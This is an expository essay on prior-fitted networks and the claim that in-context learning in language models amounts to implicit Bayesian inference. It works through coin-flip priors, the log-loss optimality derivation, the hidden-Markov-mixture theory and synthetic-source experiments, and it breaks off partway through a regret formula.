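# What prior-fitted networks show about in-context learning in language models

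## Prior-fitted networks and language models as learners from context

In-context learning means that a model predicts better because of examples in its input, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay unchanged. The term is best known from large language models, neural networks that predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give an example with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The input states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although the input doesn't name the task and OpenAI had not explicitly trained the model to learn from examples. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) describes such behavior as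 an inner loop of adaptation within one context, which emerges from an outer loop of training over many contexts.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are designed to learn from context. A PFN is a transformer, like most language models, but it is trained entirely on synthetic datasets drawn from a distribution its designer specified. Given a real dataset and a new input, the trained network returns a probability distribution over the missing answer in a single pass. The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which works on tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on classification tasks, TabPFN in 2.8 seconds outperformed an ensemble of the strongest rival methods that had been tuned for four hours.

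A PFN's behavior can be explained as approximate Bayesian inference under the distribution that generated its training data. Many researchers explain in-context learning in language models the same way, but it is not obvious how much of the explanation applies there.

### One coin under two priors

Take a coin whose bias, its probability of landing heads, is unknown. The bias is the latent task, meaning the unobserved quantity that generated the examples. A prior is a probability distribution over latent tasks before any example is seen. Once there are flips to look at, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each bias by the probability of those flips under that bias, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior. The posterior predictive distribution is the forecast for the next flip, averaged over all biases with the posterior as weights. With θ for the latent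 task, D for the data and y for the next observation:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Suppose ten flips of a coin give seven heads. If every bias θ between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, and its mean is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2). The forecast for heads on the next flip is therefore 8/12, or about 0.667.

Now suppose the coin came from a mint that makes equal numbers of only two kinds, with biases 0.2 and 0.8. The observed flips have probability 0.8⁷ × 0.2³ under the higher bias and 0.2⁷ × 0.8³ under the lower one, a ratio of 256 to 1. The forecast for heads is (256 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/257 = 205/257, or 0.798.

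The two priors lead to different forecasts from the same data, and each forecast is the best available if its prior is right. Early forecasts reveal very little about which prior is in use, because both priors give 0.5 before the first flip, and after a single head the uniform prior gives 0.667 and the two-point prior gives 0.68. More data does not always bring the forecasts closer. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the forecast is 71/102, or about 0.696, under the uniform prior and 0.8 under the two-point prior. Further flips at the same rate will leave the second forecast at 0.8, because the two-point prior gave no probability to a bias of 0.7.

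Log loss scores these forecasts by the negative logarithm of the probability each gave to the actual outcome. If the eleventh flip is heads, the loss is 0.585 bits for the forecast of 0.667 and 0.326 bits for the forecast of 0.798. If it is tails, the losses are 1.585 and 2.305 bits. The forecast of 0.798 has the lower loss on average if the mint exists.

Trained networks show the same difference as the arithmetic. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on each of these two priors, with a fresh bias for every sequence. They compared each network with the exact Bayesian predictor, the posterior predictive distribution under that network's training prior. Each network closely followed the predictor for its own prior at every bias they tested.

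### Training a prior-fitted network

The PFN recipe produces such a predictor without anyone having to work out the integrals. With the two-point coin prior it would run as follows:

1. Draw a latent task from the prior: pick 0.2 or 0.8 at random.
2. Draw a dataset from that task: flip the coin eleven times.
3. Hide one label, say the result of the eleventh flip.
4. Give the network the other ten results and have it output a probability for the hidden one.
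5. Compute the log loss and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.
6. Discard the dataset and start again with a new coin.

The network never sees the bias, only flips. To do well over millions of rounds it has to use the visible flips as evidence about the hidden one, to the degree that the prior warrants. (Coins are an awkward case for the original PFN design in practice. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the future of the method, show that it has trouble counting identical examples.)

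In the 2021 paper, a dataset D consists of pairs (x, y), and the network q predicts y for a new x. Each training round hides several labels instead of one, and the split between visible and hidden points varies at random, so one network learns to handle datasets of different sizes. Training minimizes the average of −log q(y | x, D) over datasets drawn from the prior. Müller and colleagues prove that the posterior predictive distribution minimizes this average.

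The designer of a PFN only has to supply a program that generates datasets. Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older method that explores the posterior by random steps, needs a formula for the posterior up to a constant. A PFN doesn't, so its designer can use priors that the older methods can't handle. One simple choice is to draw the weights of a small neural network at random, feed it random inputs and treat its outputs as the labels. TabPFN's prior is more elaborate. The generating program draws a size and a difficulty level for the table, then a graph of causes and effects. It sends random noise through the graph, where small neural networks, decision trees and other functions transform it, and takes the table's columns from randomly chosen points in the graph. Hollmann and colleagues used about 100 million of these tables for each training run. They used real tables only after training, as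 input to the network with its weights fixed.

### Language-model pretraining in the same terms

Much of this description also fits language models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, documents a current training process in full. The network starts from its initial weights and receives sequences of about 8,000 tokens from web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. It learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and the usual score for these predictions is again log loss.

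In PFN terms, the document is the dataset and the next token is the hidden label. The latent task is whatever the parts of a document have in common, which could be a subject, a format or an author's habits. PFN training starts by drawing a latent task from a prior, but language model pretraining has no such step. People wrote most of the documents for their own reasons, and the developers collected them. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, including worked solutions, rewritten text and dialogues, but the full mixture still has no stated distribution over latent tasks.

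Training also continues after pretraining. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of more carefully selected data, with the same objective. In post-training, reinforcement learning changed the weights to favor behavior that a verifier scored as successful, and fine-tuning on demonstrations followed. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards outcomes instead of probabilities for held-out data, so an argument based on log loss covers pretraining but doesn't automatically extend to the finished model.

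### The claim that language models are implicitly Bayesian

This section examines the claim that language models do implicitly what PFNs do by design. On this view, a language model has, in effect, a prior over latent tasks. The examples in a prompt update this prior to a posterior, and the model's next-token probabilities are the posterior predictive distribution.

Xie and colleagues gave the best-known version of the claim. In their account, each document is generated from a latent concept drawn at the start. One such concept is the pattern of short biographies, which tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well must infer the concept from the opening, and the same ability lets it infer the concept behind a list of names and nationalities in a prompt.

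Ordinary biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a prompt made of separate examples is improbable as training text. "An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" proves that a model can still infer the concept the examples share, provided that each example carries enough information about it to outweigh the mismatch. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, and that this distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which unseen states follow one another by chance and generate the tokens. It does not establish whether web text resembles such a mixture closely enough for the result to apply.

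Others have reached similar views by different routes. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) argues that rapid adaptation in context should be expected, because minimizing log loss over many random data sources leads to a Bayesian predictor for the pretraining distribution. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a growing body of work that takes the Bayesian view, under which the model's predictions would arise from an implicitly defined prior and likelihood. Hollmann and colleagues, who work on PFNs, call in-context learning "the same mechanism" that led to the performance of large language models.

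The doubts concern general-purpose language models more than transformers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) accepts that transformers can approximate Bayesian inference when trained for it, but cites findings that general-purpose language models depart from it, for example by weighting evidence by its place in the prompt. *Position* (2026), which argues for putting Bayesian methods into the software that coordinates AI agents, raises the more basic difficulty that it is often unclear which single Bayesian predictor a pretrained language model is supposed to match.

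A weaker version of the claim is that the network only roughly approximates Bayesian inference. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a Bayesian model can still help to explain such a system. That seems right, but it makes the claim easy to satisfy after the fact, because some prior will fit almost any single forecast. For example, suppose a model forecasts heads with probability 0.75 after seven heads in ten flips. Neither of the two coin priors gives that number, but a prior with density proportional to θ⁴ gives exactly 12/16. The effective prior, the one whose exact Bayesian predictions match what a trained network does, is therefore useful only if it also predicts forecasts that were not used to find it.

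### Where the two cases differ

| | Prior-fitted network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Chosen: the designer wrote the program that draws latent tasks | Implicit: it has to be inferred from the training text or the model's behavior |
| Data | Exchangeable: reordering the examples leaves their probability the same | Ordered: shuffled text is usually no longer plausible text |
| Architecture | Permutation-invariant: reordering the examples leaves the output the same | Position-sensitive: a positional encoding tells the network where each token stands |
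| Training supply | Unlimited fresh draws from the prior | A finite corpus, followed by post-training |

The "prior" in the first row would be an implicit prior over latent tasks, acquired in training. This is compatible with the claim in *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) that a language model starts out with no prior over possible languages, only the generic tendencies of its architecture, and must get every regularity from its corpus. Saying that a model has an implicit prior also doesn't imply uncertainty about the network's weights. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) makes this explicit for its own experiments, where "Bayesian" describes the function from inputs to predictions.

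A PFN's designer can always generate another million datasets from the same distribution, for training or testing, but no such generator exists for the web. Repetition is a smaller difference. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the smaller models of the open OLMo 2 family made one pass over 4 trillion tokens of text, and the largest made about one and a half passes. A language model may therefore train on most of its documents only once, much as a PFN does.

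Researchers can change the entry in one row of a column and leave others alone, which they could hardly do with a commercial language model. For example, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a transformer to predict the next byte of ordered sequences from a prior they had designed, and Agarwal and colleagues combined designed priors with an architecture that has positional encodings.

### What a controlled comparison can establish

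Agarwal and colleagues compare such systems to wind tunnels. Natural language has no known correct posterior to check a model against, and large models are so entangled with their training data that no one can separate inference from recall. In one of their tests, a transformer had to infer a random one-to-one pairing of 20 symbols from examples. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such pairings and training used only 100,000, so the network could not have relied on memorized pairings.

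A known prior also lets researchers identify where an error comes from. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) divides a PFN's error on real data into three parts. In the coin example, prior error arises if the real bias is 0.7 but the designer allowed only 0.2 and 0.8. Context error arises because ten flips leave the bias uncertain even under a good prior. Amortization error is the network's failure to reproduce the exact answer, as when it outputs 0.65 where the posterior predictive distribution gives 0.667. With a language model, an observer sees only the combined result and can't tell an accurate calculation under an unsuitable prior from a poor calculation under a sensible one.

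Engineered systems can show that transformers are capable of Bayesian prediction, and under which conditions. If a network with a known prior and unlimited data deviates from the exact Bayesian predictor in some way, the same deviation in a language model is only weak evidence that the language model has no prior.

Showing what language models actually do, rather than what is possible, requires evidence from the models themselves. Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, though they add that similar structures may underlie reasoning in large models. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) is more skeptical and argues that findings from purely synthetic data or toy-sized transformers are hard to scale to models that learned from real text. That is a fair objection to conclusions about mechanism. It is a weaker objection to using PFNs as a source of tests, because a prediction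 that a designed prior makes possible in one network can often be restated for another and checked.

In their 2025 position paper, Müller and colleagues, who invented PFNs, answer the objection that PFNs scale badly, but concede that the method will not suit every problem. They expect language modeling, because of its size, to keep doing better with "a non-Bayesian treatment", though they don't argue the point further. Their remark is about how best to build a language model, so it is consistent with the view several of them express in the TabPFN paper that trained PFNs and language models rely on the same mechanism.

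## What minimizing prediction loss guarantees

Developers train both prior-fitted networks (PFNs) and language models to reduce log loss. The same short derivation shows what either kind of network would compute if this training succeeded completely, but its conditions are much easier to check for a PFN.

### From log loss to the posterior predictive distribution

Write c for the context, meaning everything the network can see when it makes a forecast, and y for what comes next. For a PFN, c is a dataset and a new input. For a language model, it is the text so far. Let p be the distribution that the training examples come from, and q(y | c) the network's forecast. The expected log loss is

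L(q) = Σ_c p(c) Σ_y p(y | c) [−log q(y | c)]

with integrals in place of sums for continuous quantities. Since −log q equals −log p + log(p/q), the loss splits into two parts:

L(q) = Σ_c p(c) Σ_y p(y | c) [−log p(y | c)] + Σ_c p(c) Σ_y p(y | c) log [p(y | c) / q(y | c)]

The first part doesn't contain q, so training can't change it. It is the average entropy of the source, the loss that remains even for a perfect forecaster. The second part is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the forecast q is from the true conditional distribution p:

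L(q) = constant + Σ_c p(c) KL(p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c))

A KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number z, log z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q/p gives

−KL = Σ_y p log(q/p) ≤ Σ_y p (q/p − 1) = Σ_y q − Σ_y p ≤ 0

and the divergence is zero only if q = p. The loss is therefore lowest when q(y | c) = p(y | c) in every context with positive probability.

The latent task comes in only at the last step. If the training examples came from a process that first draws a latent task θ, the ordinary rules of probability give

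p(y | c) = ∫ p(y | θ, c) p(θ | c) dθ

which is the posterior predictive distribution. The network doesn't have to compute the posterior over θ on the way. As *TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on generating tables, puts it, such a model averages over the latent task without inferring it explicitly.

In the coin example, the mint makes coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8. After seven heads in ten flips, the exact forecast of 0.798 has an expected loss of 0.727 bits on the next flip, while the forecast of 0.667 has an expected loss of 0.787 bits. The difference of about 0.061 bits is the KL divergence between the two forecasts.

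This derivation doesn't require the data to be exchangeable or the prior to be chosen by anyone. The context can be half a sentence, where word order matters, and p can be whatever process produced the documents. Summing the losses at every position extends the argument to a whole document. A language model that minimized its expected log loss would therefore reproduce the conditional distributions of its training source, just as a PFN would.

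### When the guarantee holds

Müller and colleagues' result assumes that the network can represent the target, meaning that some setting of its weights produces p exactly. If none does, the best the network can reach is the representable forecast with the smallest average divergence from p. The original PFN had trouble counting identical coin flips because it could not represent the target.

Training must also reach the optimum, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. Müller and colleagues point out that a PFN cannot overfit because its training datasets never repeat, and that any real improvement in the training loss brings it closer to the exact posterior predictive distribution. A language model can also lower its training loss by memorizing text that repeats in its corpus.

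The remaining error is harder to judge for text. With a simple designed prior, a researcher can compute the constant in L(q) and subtract it to get the average divergence. The entropy of web text is unknown, so a loss of two bits per token could be nearly all entropy or could include a substantial error.

Finally, the guarantee holds only for contexts with positive probability under the training distribution. The loss weights each context's divergence by the context's probability, p(c), so forecasts in contexts that never occur don't affect it, and forecasts in rare contexts barely do. If a prompt has a probability of one in a billion, an error of 10 bits on it adds only a hundred-millionth of a bit to the average loss.

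*Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a toy language. Every sentence in the language obeys two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero. A transformer trained on the language still completed such prompts with matching counts 43.7% of the time. The researchers then trained two more networks with an extra loss term on rule-breaking prompts, using helpful data for one and poisoned data for the other. All three networks reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of matching the counts differed widely.

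A network's behavior in such contexts depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of architecture and training that favor one solution over others with the same loss. Feder and Urbanke likewise warn that Bayesian behavior "cannot be inferred from good average loss alone". This matters for in-context learning because the prompts people write to test it are often unusual as text.

### How close the original PFN came

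Müller and colleagues checked their network against Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. Under such a prior, the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel determines how strongly the values at nearby inputs are correlated. With a fixed kernel, linear algebra gives the exact posterior predictive distribution, which can be compared with the trained network's predictions.

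The PFN was trained on function values drawn from a Gaussian process at random points in a unit cube. It output a bar chart with a probability for each of many small intervals, which can approximate a smooth density more closely as the number of bars grows. In plots with one input dimension, the network's means and confidence intervals are almost impossible to tell apart from the exact ones, so arrows mark the largest differences. In a harder test, with five input dimensions and up to 2,000 examples per dataset, the network's loss came very close to that of the exact predictor, and training on more synthetic datasets brought it closer.

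The researchers then made the kernel's settings random too, which leaves no formula for the exact answer. The derivation above still lets us compare methods, because the constant is the same for all of them. The method with the lower expected loss on data from the prior is closer, on average, to the exact posterior predictive distribution. The PFN came closer than both a method that fits the single most plausible setting and a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. It was more than 200 times faster than the first and at least 1,000 times faster than the second.

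These strong results show that ordinary training can get close to the optimum in a setting that suits the guarantee well. The test datasets came from the training prior, the supply of data was unlimited, and the network had ample capacity for smooth functions. The results do not show how a PFN behaves on data that its prior does not cover.

### A weak and a strong sense of "Bayesian"

A language model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the ones before it. Multiplying its forecasts together gives a probability for any whole sequence:

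q(x₁, …, x_T) = q(x₁) q(x₂ | x₁) ⋯ q(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

By the chain rule, an autoregressive model's next-token predictions multiply to give a joint distribution over sequences. Each prediction is therefore that joint distribution conditioned on the text so far. In this weak sense, any autoregressive model is Bayesian.

Statisticians have long known that a procedure can be Bayesian if it specifies only forecasts. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues note in *Bayesian predictive inference without a prior* (2021) that a forecaster can assign the predictive distributions directly, without selecting a prior. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem ensures that these distributions combine into a single distribution over infinite sequences. *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022) adds that whether such a procedure is Bayesian doesn't depend on how the data are actually generated.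 An untrained network with random weights therefore counts as Bayesian in this sense, just as a trained one does.

In the strong sense, the model averages over a specified family of latent tasks, with weights given by a specified prior and updated by the data. A PFN trained on the mint's coins could fit this description, because its family (two biases) and prior (equal chances) were fixed before anyone looked at its forecasts. We can therefore check its forecasts against those that the family and prior imply.

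It is tempting to get from the weak sense to the strong one by saying that there must be some family of latent tasks over which the model averages. There always is, but this tells us almost nothing. Take a bad predictor of coin flips, one that gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip, 0.1 after a head and 0.9 after a tail, whatever the coin. For two flips, its joint distribution is:

| Sequence | Probability |
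|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.05 |
| heads, tails | 0.45 |
| tails, heads | 0.45 |
| tails, tails | 0.05 |

We can treat each of the four sequences as a latent task that always produces that sequence, with the table as the prior. After one head, Bayes' rule eliminates the two tasks that begin with tails. The remaining tasks, head-head and head-tail, have prior weights of 0.05 and 0.45, which rescale to 0.1 and 0.9, so the posterior predictive probability of another head is 0.1. Under this description, the bad predictor is averaging over latent tasks by Bayes' rule. The same construction works for any distribution over sequences of any length.

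Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997), in *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*, discuss this problem for economists. Their main example is a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed. One can describe the resulting sequences as a mixture over biases, as a single task with nothing to infer, or as one task per infinite sequence, and all these descriptions give the same forecasts. The authors propose two requirements for a natural description:

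- It must be learnable. After a long history, an observer should predict about as well as someone who was told which latent task is in force.
- Its tasks must provide patterns. Someone who knows the task should gain nothing from early observations when forecasting the distant future.

If each sequence is its own task, the task is not learnable, because no number of coin flips reveals the rest of the sequence. Treating all sequences as a single task provides no pattern, because a long run with many heads still changes the forecast. Only the mixture over biases is both learnable and provides a pattern.

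For exchangeable sequences, de Finetti's theorem provides such a family. Ye, Yang and colleagues start from that case in *Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti* (2024). Other results cover some sequences in which order matters. Jackson and colleagues prove that a natural description exists and is essentially unique if events far apart eventually become nearly independent given a long enough history. In *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014), Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove a somewhat weaker kind of learnability for stationary processes, whose statistics stay the same over time.

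Text doesn't clearly satisfy either condition. Documents end, and their openings differ from their conclusions. Jackson and colleagues also construct a process that keeps introducing new coins, so there is always something important left to learn, and show that no description of it passes both tests. A long novel that keeps introducing characters may be closer to that process than to a single coin. The strong sense therefore requires a proposal about what the latent tasks in text are.

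### A mixture of hidden Markov models

In the best-known proposal, by Xie and colleagues, the training distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models. Each document has a latent concept θ that determines the transition probabilities between hidden states, so the mixture's components come from a specified family.

A prompt comes from a different process than a document does. It contains n examples of k tokens each, and the last token of each example is the answer. All the examples use the same concept θ*, but each starts from a new hidden state, and a delimiter such as a line break separates them. The transitions that would be improbable in a document occur where one example ends and the next begins.

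The proof compares θ* with each rival concept θ. By Bayes' rule, their relative weight after the prompt is

p(θ | prompt) / p(θ* | prompt) = [p(θ) / p(θ*)] × exp(n · r)

where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Tokens inside the examples favor θ* on average, while the junctions may favor the rival. The distinguishability condition requires that, for every rival,

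Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side measures how far the rival's predictions are from those of the prompt's own distribution, summed over the k tokens of an example. The right side is an upper limit on how much the unusual start and the delimiter can mislead. Suppose each example provides 3 bits of evidence for θ* on average and each junction can mislead by at most 2 bits. The net evidence is then at least 1 bit per example on average, so 20 examples favor θ* over the rival by about a million to one.

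Under this condition, Xie and colleagues prove that as n grows without limit, the answer the model ranks as most probable becomes the one that is truly most probable. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model's probabilities are correct. A model that gave "Polish" a probability of 0.4 where the correct value was 0.9 could satisfy it, as long as no other answer scored higher. Under further assumptions, Xie and colleagues also show that when some rival concepts are too similar to θ* to be told apart from it, the remaining excess error shrinks as the examples get longer, because similar concepts give similar answers.

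### What the GINC experiments found

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens drawn from a uniform mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

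They also removed parts of the setup to see which ones mattered. With only one concept in the training data, extra examples in the prompt didn't help. In-context learning also failed when the training data had random transitions, even though the network then saw every possible pair of neighboring tokens. In-context learning therefore depended on the mixture of concepts. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts outside the training family.

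The results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens, with 64 examples of 10 tokens each, also bear on how much log loss guarantees:

| Network | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

Xie and colleagues emphasize that the 16-layer transformer was more accurate than the 12-layer one at the same loss. With these error margins, that difference could be due to chance. The LSTM is more convincing evidence because it was much more accurate than the larger transformers despite a slightly worse loss. We would expect this if prompts are so improbable under the training distribution that errors on them barely affect the loss. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models. That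 resemblance would be an inductive bias.

The GINC results thus support the idea that a mixture of latent concepts in the training data can produce in-context learning. They are weaker evidence that the networks computed the posterior predictive distribution, since accuracy only checks the top answer. Reordering the same four examples also changed the accuracy of a four-layer transformer by 10 to 40%. This alone doesn't rule out Bayesian inference, because the order of examples can carry information in a mixture of hidden Markov models.

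### How far the premises fit real text

The hidden Markov models are the least realistic part of the theory, but also the easiest to replace. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) proves results for any mixture of tasks, with a finite number of examples, under assumptions it describes as mild. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also proves results for finite data instead of the infinite limit. Since any distribution is some mixture, assuming a mixture doesn't rule anything out. The theorems must therefore depend on their assumptions about the tasks, such as how easily the examples distinguish them.

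The premise that the prompt's concept belongs to the training family is harder to defend. Networks trained on GINC failed when the concept was outside that family, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that with large real datasets it is difficult to test whether a task was in the training data. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) argues that picking out one component of a mixture doesn't account for how flexible and open-ended prompting is. It proposes that language models exploit the compositional structure of language, in which the same operation can apply to many entities. Treating combinations of operations as latent tasks too would preserve the Bayesian account, but would require specifying a much larger family and its prior.

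The theory's premises about junctions seem too strong in assuming that the delimiter is similarly likely under every concept. In real text, line breaks are far more common in lists, poems and code than in ordinary prose, so the delimiter is evidence about the kind of document. The premises also seem too pessimistic about how improbable prompts are. The web contains many quizzes, glossaries and tables that look like prompts, so a list of names and nationalities may be much more probable for a language model trained on them than the theory assumes.

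The assumption of an exact fit causes the most serious difficulty. Reizinger and colleagues work within the same mixture of hidden Markov models. They prove that, for any positive KL divergence from the mixture, however small, and any sufficiently long prompt, there is a model within that divergence whose top answer is wrong. Near-perfect training loss therefore doesn't imply in-context learning, even where the theorem's other premises hold. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would ever produce one. GINC's networks did learn in context, although they fitted their data only approximately, so an explanation of their success has to include the inductive biases that kept training away from the bad solutions. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, reach a similar conclusion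 for compositional tasks.

In the philosophical critique *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) starts by accepting that an ideal predictor trained on such a mixture performs implicit Bayesian inference under the theorem's assumptions, but points out that this is "not a theorem that arbitrary natural-language prompts implement Bayesian inference". That is correct, and Xie and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

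The critique's more far-reaching point is that Bayes' rule moves probability among hypotheses that are already available, and doesn't explain how a learner came to have them. This applies to the strong sense of "Bayesian", because training a language model has to produce whatever plays the role of the family of latent tasks, and the update rule doesn't explain how. Wu is mainly interested in causal understanding in David Hume's sense, and much of that argument has no bearing on whether a model's forecasts match those of a Bayesian predictor.

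Wu also gives a small formal example in which two systems hold the same posterior and report the same probabilities, but only one uses the posterior to classify new inputs. Giving the same forecasts on one kind of question therefore doesn't guarantee success on another. Wu also cites experiments in which language models trained on facts that gave a name followed by a description often failed to produce the name when given the description, though they did better when the fact was in the prompt. Log loss rewards predicting text in the order it was written and doesn't directly reward the reverse inference.

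Even if every condition held, the distribution that minimizes log loss on text would still only forecast what people write. If writers mention coins mostly when something surprising happens, a perfect language model will assign a high probability to surprising outcomes when a story mentions a coin. Wu makes this point about reports and events in general, and cites a study in which text-only models tracked how often texts mention an object's colors more closely than they tracked human judgments of those colors.

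## When the prior is known: how well it predicts the trained network

When the prior is written down, researchers can compute what exact Bayesian inference would do in a given situation and compare that with the trained network's response. Feder and Urbanke did this for six kinds of random source. They compared losses on ordinary test sequences and also used the prior to predict how their transformers would respond to sequences from outside the training distribution.

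One of their two coin networks was trained on a uniform prior over the coin's bias, and the other on a two-point prior at 0.2 and 0.8. On coins with either of those two biases, an exact predictor with the two-point prior should do better than one with the uniform prior, because it doesn't have to use flips to rule out other biases. Its computed advantage over 256 predictions is 2.290 bits. The network trained on the two-point prior beat the other by 2.293 bits, with a standard error of 0.015.

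### Sources with shared structure

The other five sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. A table describes such a chain, with one row for each current token that lists the probability of each possible next token. Feder and Urbanke sampled a new table for every training sequence, so the network could learn only what the tables have in common.

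Each row is the product of L random probability vectors, where L is the depth, multiplied entry by entry and rescaled to sum to one. At depth zero every next token is equally likely, and at greater depths a few tokens have most of the probability.

| Source | Common to all sequences | New in each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | The prior on the bias | The bias |
| Product, known encoding | Each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of coordinates (8 × 8), and each coordinate follows its own chain | The two coordinate tables and their depths |
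| Product, hidden encoding | Each of 16 tokens stands for a pair (2 × 8) | The two tables, and which token stands for which pair |
| Uniform base | All 64 rows have the same depth | The depth and the rows |
| Shared base | All 64 rows are distorted copies of one list of token frequencies | The list, the depth and the rows |
| Pooled | Three of the 64-token families, equally likely | The family and all its unknowns |

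The unknowns in the last column make up the latent task θ, and the exact Bayesian predictor averages over all of them. Its posterior depends on the whole sequence so far, so observations made after one token can change the forecast after another. For the hidden encoding, the calculation includes a sum over 259,459,200 ways to arrange 16 tokens into pairs.

Feder and Urbanke measured each predictor's regret, its expected extra loss compared with a forecaster who knows θ. Even the exact predictor has some regret because it must learn θ from the sequence, so the network should be judged by how much its regret exceeds the exact predictor's.

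With the known encoding, the gap between a two-layer network and the exact predictor was as large as 0.124 bits per token after 32 tokens, but it was within 0.01 bits after 1,024. Four-layer networks cut the maximum gap to less than 0.05 bits. To bring regret down to a given level, the two-layer network needed the same number of tokens as the exact predictor in six of twelve comparisons and about 20% more in the other six. For the shared base, two-layer networks were up to 0.22 bits worse than the exact predictor after 64 tokens, while eight-layer networks with more training were less than 0.007 bits worse.

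### Why hidden structure needed eight layers

The hidden encoding was the hardest source to learn. The table gives the gap after 1,024 tokens, in bits, for two training runs that started from different random weights:

| Layers | Training sequences | Gap, run 1 | Gap, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 million | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 25.6 million | 0.091 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 6.4 million | 0.071 | 0.037 |
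| 4 | 25.6 million | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| 8 | 25.6 million | 0.0024 | 0.0018 |

Four times as much training barely helped the two-layer networks. After the shorter training, their regrets were 0.143 and 0.134 bits, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 tokens as an ordinary Markov chain and ignores the coordinates. The exact predictor's regret was 0.038 bits. So these networks did about as well as a Bayesian predictor with the wrong prior, though similar regret doesn't prove that they made the same predictions.

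Feder and Urbanke suggest an explanation based on three steps in the exact calculation: select the relevant earlier positions, count what followed them, and turn the counts into a forecast. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can do the selecting and counting. The feed-forward layers then have to learn the map from counts to forecasts, which depends on the prior. Predicting coin flips requires no selection. With a known encoding, attention can select earlier tokens that share a coordinate with the current one, and a single layer is enough in principle.

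With a hidden encoding, the network must first infer which tokens share a coordinate. Such tokens tend to have related successors, but this is visible only in a 16 × 16 table of counts. Some layers must build the counts before later layers can compare them and group the tokens for the forecast. The eight-layer networks had their largest gaps, 0.022 to 0.025 bits, after 256 tokens. At that point the evidence favors some encodings but does not yet identify one, so the average over encodings is hardest to imitate.

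This account fits the results, but nobody has yet looked inside these networks to confirm it. The eight-layer networks were also wider than the others and were trained on a different schedule, so depth alone may not explain their success.

### Four tests beyond the training conditions

In the mismatch test, Feder and Urbanke took the known-encoding source and randomly relabeled its 64 tokens. The source was exactly as predictable as before, but the coordinates that the network had learned to read no longer followed separate chains. An exact predictor that keeps its training prior can only fit two separate chains, so it never recovers, however long the sequence. Its regret approaches

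R = H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

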